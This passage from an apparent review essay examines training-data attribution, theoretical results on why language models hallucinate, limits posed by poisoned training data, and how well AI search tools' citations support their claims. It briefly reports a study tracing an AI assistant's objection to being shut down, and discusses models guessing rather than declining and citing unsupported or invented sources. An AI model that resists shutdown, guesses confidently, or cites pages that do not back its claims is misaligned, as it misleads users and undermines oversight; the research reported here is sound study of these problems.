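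The researchers replaced the loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks that factor, and scored each document by its highest-scoring tokens only. They report the effect of each change separately for the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients together, in a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents present. Selecting tokens alone raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00, meaning the method found all 50 documents for each fact. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Standard TRAK was not one of the six because it does not score single tokens.

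Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on an existing set of facts, deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Deleting TRAK's top-ranked documents reduced the model's accuracy by 8 per cent with the old loss and by 40 per cent with the new one. For EK-FAC, the reduction grew from 30 to 46 per cent with both changes. Token selection mattered much less here than on the invented facts.

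This is strong evidence against the claim that tracing is impossible in principle. Like other models, the one in the experiment had no index of its training data, and it learned each fact from fifty documents. Someone with access to both the model and the documents could still find all fifty. TRAK failed because of its method, since the information it missed was recoverable.

Tracing a commercial model's answers is much harder. The invented facts had one-token answers, and the model learned them in a short, separate round of training. Many also contained unique names, so BM25, which only compares words, without using the model, did well throughout. The best number of tokens to keep differed between tasks, and for real data there are no known answers to tune this number on.

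A harder test gave worse results. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine small models on the articles, then asked the models questions about them, sometimes in disguised or roundabout forms. They also added decoys with the same topic and much of the same wording as an article, but with the facts needed for the answer removed or altered. Their best tracing method placed a true source in its top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best ordinary search method. It missed almost half the time even though the researchers had trained it on answers whose sources they knew, and the source was always among a few thousand articles and their variants.

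### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the model learned each fact from the documents that stated it. In ordinary training, the documents a model learns a fact from can differ from those that state it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues showed this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model of eight billion weights. They measured a passage's influence by training the model on it for one more step and recording how much more probable the right answer became. Sentences that stated the fact raised the probability by 0.52 per cent on average. Those picked by their gradient-based method, TrackStar, raised it by 0.90 per cent, although fewer of them stated the fact. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences it picked raised the probability by only 0.41 per cent.

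They also searched the model's entire training set, 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Even with each gradient compressed to 65,536 numbers, the index took up 87 terabytes. For about half the facts, at least one of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but the passage TrackStar ranked highest was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations, here between a name and a nationality. An accurate trace of a correct answer can therefore lead to a page that does not mention the answer's subject. Checking the claim requires a page about Shumye, though the professor's biography is more useful for finding out whether the model had learned the fact or guessed it.

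This gap narrowed as the models grew from 154 million to eight billion weights and as they trained on more text. Current models are much larger, so the documents that influence their factual answers may more often state those facts, but that is an extrapolation from small models that are now two years old.

Open-ended text from larger models may be harder to trace to training data. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages were unrelated texts that shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. A reader can see the shared theme, but a search for matching words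 would not find it.

Style seems to draw on even more of the training data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia or on old books. They then trained copies of a model to make a generated sentence more or less likely, and looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the copies. For factual sentences, one training step on the top passage changed the sentence's likelihood by 134 per cent, while a step on the top 20 together changed it by only 77 per cent. For literary text, the change grew from 98 per cent with one passage to 471 per cent with 20. Because the models were small, the researchers could check the method by retraining without the passages it had picked, though they did this for only four sentences. The method found more influential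 passages than the three rival methods tested.

Different methods also rank the same training documents differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only when methods based on shared words were compared with those based on similarity of meaning. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning.

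Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the families measure different things. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a copyright dispute, for example, a developer could choose a method that gives a writer's book little weight, and the writer could choose one that gives it a lot. Neither result would be strong evidence unless both sides had agreed on the method before seeing the scores.

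### Undisclosed training data

Every one of these methods requires access to the training data, and gradient-based methods also need the weights. Most companies behind widely used models do not publish their training data. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training set, so a large AI company could offer something similar for its own models, but an outsider could not. Gurioli and colleagues say their results on code also depend on access to the training data. Someone who wants to know which documents lay behind a ChatGPT answer therefore lacks the data needed to find out, even before any technical problems arise. A law or a contract could provide access to the data without any change in how models learn.

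Companies have reasons besides trade secrets to keep their training data closed. Liu and colleagues note that a tracing tool makes copyrighted, private or offensive material in the data easier to find. Copyright holders might welcome that, but people whose personal details are in the data might not. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) argues that secrecy deprives authors of recognition, because "credit cannot be claimed for a use that cannot be observed".

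### Credit for absorbed ideas

*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and use a paragraph it produces. The paragraph closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith. The researchers have never heard of Smith, and the model does not mention her, so she gets no credit for an idea on which their essay depends.

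Who is to blame depends on where the model got the idea. If the researchers had pasted Smith's paper into the prompt and failed to review it, this would be ordinary negligence. If the model had retrieved the paper from the web, someone could in theory have followed the link, and the fault would lie with the tool or its users. If the idea came from the model's weights, possibly nobody involved could have known its source.

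*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* calls this plagiarism and says it is probably present in much of the recent scientific literature. Earp and colleagues disagree with the label, because the researchers in their example neither deceived anyone nor neglected their notes. They point out that in plagiarism, one person usually gains credit they have not earned and another loses credit they deserve. Disclosing the use of AI addresses the unearned credit, but even a complete record of every prompt and reply would not give Smith the credit Smith deserves.

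People have always passed on ideas after forgetting where they came from. A senior colleague who read Smith decades ago might suggest Smith's argument as if it were new. Earp and colleagues think this could happen more often with AI, and that nobody would then bear the share of the blame that the colleague would.

They also concede that Smith's paper may not have influenced the paragraph. A model that has learned a lot about a subject might arrive at the same idea by chance, and would then have written the same thing even if Smith had never published. A text as common as the Bible almost certainly influences an output that resembles it, but one obscure article might not. Current methods agree too weakly with one another for anyone to determine reliably whether a single paper among billions of documents influenced an output.

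According to the 4gravitons blog post *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), academic citation does not depend on tracing where an idea came from. Scholars must cite whoever published an idea first, even if that person had little influence and others later rediscovered the idea on their own. On this view, the researchers owe Smith a citation whether or not the model trained on her paper. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* instead treats a citation as "an explicit, intentional expression of influence".

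The blog post describes academic practice better, at least in this case. A reviewer who notices that Smith had the idea first will ask for the citation, regardless of whether the researchers had read Smith's paper or their model had been trained on it. Smith's problem is therefore easier to solve than Earp and colleagues suggest, because a good literature search could find the paper without anyone examining a model. A search does not help people whose work contributed a great deal to the model's training but who originated none of the ideas, such as the author of a clear textbook. The post acknowledges that rewarding scholars for the impact of their ideas would require some way of tracking where ideas arise. Crediting the textbook author does depend on tracing, and therefore on training data that companies keep private.

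For ideas that a search can find, the duty falls on whoever publishes the text. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, which summarises a letter by Radu and Rocher (2026) in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, holds researchers responsible for every claim in text they take from a model. Earp and colleagues suggest treating such text as a draft and searching the literature for earlier versions of its ideas. This search also helps the researchers themselves. Suppose, in the same example, that García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981. Researchers who do not know that the argument is Smith's are unlikely to find either paper, and may publish the error again.

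## Does the training method make some errors unavoidable?

Even a complete list of a model's training documents cannot explain a false statement that appears in none of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They argue that standard training would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions from quite different assumptions, which mostly determine how much each result matters in practice.

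### Generating true statements and recognising them

The goal of pretraining is a model that gives each possible text roughly the probability it has in the language the training text came from. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which does this well must generate falsehoods wherever it cannot separate true statements from false ones. A model could avoid falsehoods by always outputting "I don't know" or by reciting only error-free training text, but it would not meet the goal of pretraining.

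The plausible statements of a given kind, such as statements about people's birthdays, divide into a set V of true ones and a set E of false ones, which contain |V| and |E| statements. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives false statements zero probability. The trained model has a distribution p̂, and the model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to false statements.

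Now use the model as the judge in a quiz. Half the questions are true statements, which come up as often as they do in p, and half are false statements picked at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of questions the judge gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "Is it valid?". The last quantity, δ, is the gap between the total probability that p̂ gives to all the accepted statements and the total that p gives them. The result is

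err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and the proof takes five steps:

1. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one. Each kind is possible in half the questions, so 2·err_iiv equals the fraction of E that the judge accepts plus the probability that p gives to the true statements it rejects.
2. The model gives every accepted false statement a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge accepts a third of E, the model therefore generates those falsehoods at least a third of the time.
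3. Suppose the rejected true statements have a total probability of 40 per cent under p. Because p contains no falsehoods, this is all the probability that p gives to rejected statements. The model's total for rejected statements differs from it by δ, so it is at least 40 per cent minus δ.
4. True statements can use up only a little of that total. There are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, which makes |V|/|E| altogether. The rest goes to falsehoods.
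5. Adding the falsehoods from steps 2 and 4 gives the formula.

For a person whose birthday the training text never mentions, one date is true and 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is wrong about the true date and right about every false one, which makes err_iiv one half. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 per cent, which is about the same as the error rate of a model that picks one of the 365 dates at random.

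A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids the lower bound on errors. If "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, |V| rises to 2. The judge accepts that answer but still rejects the true date, so err_iiv remains one half. The model outputs the accepted answer with probability 1, but that answer has probability 0 in training text that always states a date. So δ is 1, and the formula only requires the error rate to exceed a negative number.

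The answer therefore depends on δ, which measures calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration, because it concerns only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce a small δ. If a model gave its accepted statements too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the training loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, and a large network can easily make an adjustment this simple. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

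### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, which a developer can calculate as the share of training statements whose subject comes up exactly once.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Einstein's appears many times, but 200 people appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20 per cent. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of the others mentions that person. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone who is not in the training text. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. When asked about a person missing from the training text, a calibrated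 model can only spread its probability over the possible dates, and it will almost always be wrong. We should therefore expect a base model, which has only been pretrained, to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

These errors need not be about the 200 people who appear once, since a model could memorise their birthdays. The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the training text. The 20 per cent figure also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, so a service whose users ask mainly about celebrities would make fewer errors.

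The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With 99 per cent probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For 1,000 statements the third term is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For 100 million, a singleton rate of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of about 18 per cent if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that errs hardly more often than the singleton rate, so nobody can make the bound much stronger.

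Other errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Can a model say anything new without erring?

The birthday result grew out of an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They had no prompts and no "I don't know", only a model that generates statements. Their bound is

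hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − miscalibration − 2K/(η|U|)

The missing mass is the probability that the next true statement from the source is absent from the training text. K is the largest possible number of facts, |U| is the number of possible statements absent from the training text, and η is the chance that the bound fails. The bound holds under three conditions: true statements are rare among all possible statements; given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true; and every unseen statement has the same expected frequency. Without the third condition, the last term grows with the size of the training text, and for a large enough text the bound guarantees nothing.

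Das and Srivastava (2026) found in *Innovation* that even an uncalibrated model hallucinates unless it never says anything new. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. Under the first two conditions alone, an innovative model also hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. It can spread its probability over many new statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false too. Because their bound on the hallucination rate does not weaken as the training text grows, more data alone would not solve the problem.

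The result depends mostly on the second condition, which is very strong. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, then with 99 per cent probability, at least 99.99 per cent of the probability that a model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Actual models, by contrast, constantly generate true sentences that nobody has written before, such as paraphrases and sums of large numbers, because the training text contains evidence about which of these are true. The condition suits facts like strangers' birthdays, and the bounds are best read as results about facts of that kind. The framework also uses "true" in a special sense, so that for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia could not contain counts as a hallucination.

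Das and Srivastava also tested very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They found that the share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that judges did not accept as reviews. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern LLMs, and that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while a model still produces new statements.

A different idealised model gives a more hopeful answer. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. An algorithm sees correct examples, one at a time, from an unknown language in a known collection, and must produce new ones. If the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. However, it may be impossible to tell when the errors have stopped, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm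 sometimes produced only a vanishing fraction of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues also found larger collections for which every algorithm can fail to produce even one correct example.

### Errors that no computer program can avoid

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a model as a computer program that turns each question into an answer. They say it hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training. Without using probabilities, they construct a set of correct answers for which the model hallucinates.

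A diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinities are larger than others, shows that correct answers can be defined so that every version of a model gets at least one question wrong. Each question has a number, and so does each version of the model, with a new version after each training example. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than version 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than version 2's reply, and so on. A computer can work out these answers, since it only has to run the model and change the reply. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the replies of all versions up to that number, so that the answer to question 10 differs from the replies of the first ten versions, every version is wrong infinitely often.

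The proof assumes that the truth could be any rule a computer can follow, including one built to contradict the model. It also assumes that the model learns only from examples of questions and answers, and eventually answers. The proof applies to any program that learns from examples, regardless of its size, its training method or whether it predicts the next token. Xu and colleagues also list practical tasks that need more computing time than the model has, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For 30 letters there are more than a billion strings, which is also too many for a person to write out.

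The diagonal argument rules out a perfect model but doesn't give an error rate, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be right nearly always. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but almost nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply in its title.

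### Accuracy, privacy and poisoned data

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) address security rather than hallucination. They argue that a model cannot be highly accurate while also protecting the people in its training data and resisting people who plant false material in that data. Their argument assumes that large models need huge amounts of unvetted text from users and must memorise much of it, and that users differ greatly from one another.

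Training repeatedly averages the weight changes computed from different people's data, and averages are hard to protect from malicious contributors. Suppose ten people each submit a number, nine submit −1, one submits +1, and exactly one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious person submitted +1, the honest average is −1. If the malicious person is one of the nine, the honest average is about −0.78. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the honest average must be off by at least 0.11 in one of them. This unavoidable error grows as the honest people's numbers differ more from each other.

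For a model with a trillion weights and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot be guaranteed to fall below a million. That corresponds to an error of 1,000 units, which is a tenth of one per cent of the quantities being averaged, since these are about a million units long in this example. An attacker might still do serious harm with an error that small by aiming at a few particular answers.

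The privacy argument concerns differential privacy, a guarantee that removing any one person's data would hardly change the model. Under its assumptions, computing an accurate and private average requires far more users than the model has weights. For large models, that would mean trillions of users, which is more people than exist. Accuracy and privacy conflict, for example, when only one person ever wrote down a particular birthday. To give that birthday correctly, the model must depend on that person's data, which the guarantee forbids.

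El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that both problems largely disappear when people's data are alike, most people are honest and each person supplies enough data. They consider these conditions unrealistic for language. They also consider vetted text too scarce to train on, since the English Wikipedia has only about four billion words. But a collection far too small for training can still be large enough for looking up a drug dose. Their argument limits what a developer can guarantee about the weights, but it doesn't settle whether a reader can check the answer.

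### Declining to answer and looking things up

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every language model, because a system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers makes no errors. The statistical bound applies to calibrated base models, but the models people use have had further training that can teach them to decline to answer.

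In practice, training has often taught models to guess when they are unsure. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of scoring. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 95 per cent chance of being right then gains half a point on average by answering, and one with a 50 per cent chance loses four points.

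Retrieval can supply facts missing from the training text. A person's birthday, for example, may be on their own website. Xu and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not cover a model with access to outside knowledge. But retrieval does not help a model that miscounts letters, and a retrieved page may not support the answer that cites it. A search may also find nothing, and the usual grading still rewards a guess when that happens.

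### How often current models err and decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2025 that even the best models scored just above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as right on these difficult questions.

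Scores have risen quickly since. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43 with 67 per cent of answers correct, so 24 per cent were wrong. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79 per cent correct, so about 12 per cent were wrong. The model declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 per cent.

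The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. For Fable 5.2 the rate was about 57 per cent (12 out of 21), so when the model lacked the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent. Their results show that a developer can train a model to decline almost every time it would otherwise err. However, a model can have a low rate without knowing much. A model that refused every question would score zero, and LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, came third.

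Which behaviour is better depends on how harmful an error is. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer counted nine times as much, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, below the zero for a model that never answered, although a model told of that penalty might decline more often. These percentages do not apply directly to everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard.

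### Checking from outside the model

These results limit how far anyone can rely on an unchecked answer, especially about an obscure fact when the model has no source to consult. They do not rule out checking, and two of the proofs assume that correct answers are available to someone. In the argument of Xu and colleagues, a computer can work out every correct answer, so a program that did so would catch every error. In the quiz of Kalai and colleagues, the judge has only the model's own probabilities, but somebody with a register of births would get every question right.

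Xu and colleagues prove that no model can eliminate its errors by itself. Asking a model to review its own answer may remove some errors, but a dependable check must use something the model lacked, such as a document, a calculation or a test. Outsiders can also examine when a model declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest setting different confidence thresholds for the model and comparing how often it answers and how often it errs at each. This requires questions with known answers but no access to the weights.

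Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that rising accuracy can increase users' blind trust and weaken the checks around a system. People already open few of the sources that AI services cite. If the remaining errors mostly concern obscure facts, readers will also be less able to notice them unaided.

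## Do the sources an AI cites support what it says?

For most readers, the easiest way to check an AI answer against an outside source is to read the pages it cites. This works only if the pages exist, the reader can open them, and they support the claims they are cited for. AI services have become good at citing real pages on the right subject, but they are much worse at citing pages that support every detail of a claim. The size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers grade the citations.

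### How a system attaches sources to its claims

Citation grounding means writing an answer from retrieved documents and linking its claims to documents that support them. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Search: the model turns the question into queries, and a search engine returns pages.
2. Select: the system picks the passages that seem relevant and places them in the model's input.
3. Write: the model drafts the answer.
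4. Attach: each claim gets a link to a page or passage.
5. Check: a person or program compares each claim with its source and corrects any mismatch.

A system can skip the last step and still produce an answer that looks well referenced.

AI systems don't cite most of the pages their searches return. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3 per cent of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9 per cent, DeepSeek 34.1 per cent and Grok 1.8 per cent. By the paper's counts, about 5 per cent of the addresses ChatGPT cited (8,930 of 168,510) were not among its search results. ChatGPT may have reached some of them by following links, but a model can also generate an address from its weights, one likely token at a time.

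Some AI systems cite sources while writing, and others add citations afterwards. A model that cites while writing has the passages in its input and predicts each reference as it predicts the rest of the text, so it can cite the wrong passage or misquote its source. Software can prevent misquotation by allowing only tokens that continue a real passage when the model is quoting. A system that cites afterwards writes the answer first and then looks for a passage to match each sentence. The passages it links to are real, but they may resemble the claim without supporting it.

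Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, using small open models. They scored each method out of 100 on how well its citations matched a list of correct documents and passages. On general-knowledge questions with Wikipedia passages, prompting Qwen3-8B to quote its sources scored 34 for documents and 13 for passages. When software replaced each inexact quotation with the closest real passage, the scores rose to 81 and 62. Writing first and citing afterwards scored 94 and 75, but the passages it cited were the least similar in meaning to the claims. On biomedical questions, citing afterwards scored only 17 for passages, compared with 44 for a method that trains models to cite as they write.

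Neither order is clearly better. The models generally found the right document more easily than the right passage. On the biomedical questions, 82 per cent of citations were to the first two of the five documents supplied, which suggests that a document's position in the input, as well as its content, affects whether it is cited.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers often grade citations with two percentages. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined them for AI search services. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that support the statement they accompany. An answer that cites many irrelevant pages alongside the right ones can have high recall but low precision.

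Suppose an AI service gives a four-sentence answer about *The Magic Flute*, with five citations:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opera premiered in Vienna in 1791. | Page A gives the city and year. Page B covers only Mozart's childhood. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the text and sang Papageno. | Page C names only the writer. Page D names only the singer. | Yes, by C and D together | 2 of 2 |
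| Mozart died that December of kidney failure. | Page E gives the date but no cause. | No | 0 of 1 |
| The opera is still among the most performed in the world. | No citation | No | None given |

The cited pages fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50 per cent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Pages C and D each support only part of their sentence, but they count because together they support all of it. Page E supports part of its sentence, but nothing supports the rest, so it does not count. The combined score, F₁, is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, here 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55 per cent.

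The last sentence lowers recall even if it is true, because the reader has nothing to check it against. Liu, Zhang and Liang apply this rule even to statements as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". Recall measures support rather than truth, so a false sentence would raise it if the cited page made the same false claim.

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four services (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people mark the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences in an answer (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that people found more helpful tended to have lower precision. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that copying closely from a page keeps a citation accurate but can leave in material that does not help the reader. These figures are a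 useful starting point, but the models tested are long out of date.

### Do the cited pages exist?

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). Between 5 and 18 per cent of the addresses, depending on the system, led to an error or no reply. They looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old webpages, where a saved copy would show that the page had once existed. If they found no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated. By this test, 3 to 13 per cent of all the addresses had probably never existed.

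Rao and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. Dead links also occur in work written by people. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that more than 70 per cent of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked.

The two deep research agents in the study differed greatly. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 web addresses per question, of which 13.3 per cent were apparently invented. OpenAI's gave 41, of which 3.5 per cent were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues report a pooled rate of 10.7 per cent for deep research agents and 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary search, but Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so their pooled rate mostly reflects that one product. In a second set of questions covering 32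 fields, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 17.4 per cent in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix, because a program can test an address without understanding the claim it is meant to support. Rao and colleagues wrote one in 83 lines of code and let three models call it while they answered 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final figures leave out the 10 to 20 per cent of addresses that the program could not classify, often because a site blocks automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final figures. The models also had to act on the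 results, and a smaller one, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

Newer agents may seldom need this help. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test of seven deep research agents on one narrow but demanding topic, the scientific literature about calcium binding. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited no invented papers. However, 37 per cent of the real papers that the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall, so many readers could not have checked them. The agents also missed many relevant papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most, but it recovered an average of only 54 per cent of the papers on a list compiled by experts, and the figure varied from 37 to 74 per cent between runs. Citation recall, despite its name, does not measure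 such omissions.

### Do the pages back the claims?

An AI may cite a working link to a page on the right topic that still doesn't support its claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, measured working links, relevance and factual support separately. They gave 14 models research questions, a search tool and instructions to write a report with citations. A program extracted each claim with its citation, fetched the page and recorded whether the link worked. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim.

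For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were relevant. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from only 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Its replacement, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 54 per cent.

The researchers also varied how many tool calls (such as searches) two of the models could make for each report. Working links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout, but support fell:

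| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong page when it has to combine more pages. This is plausible, but a longer search may also produce a report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. They also don't say how many citations there were at each depth, and the starting values could be based on very few, since 11 out of 14 is 79 per cent and 4 out of 5 is 80 per cent. The fall for GPT-5.4 is also uneven, and most of it occurs between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more searching makes citations more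 accurate, but I would not rely much on the exact size of the decline.

The marking rules probably lower all these scores. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a page cited for one fact can count as failing to support three others. A claim also fails if the judge's verdict is uncertain. For the relevance test, the judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention this limit for the support test, but if it applied there too, any claim taken from further down a long page would have failed.

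LLM judges also make mistakes. Some of the same researchers tested eight judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). They planted errors in about 60 per cent of the claims in a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, for example by calling a Taylor series a finite sum when the cited textbook defines it as infinite. A person reviewed every label. The judges rejected about 86 per cent of the claims with the subtlest errors and nearly all of those with crude ones, but they also rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of the citations that supported their claims.

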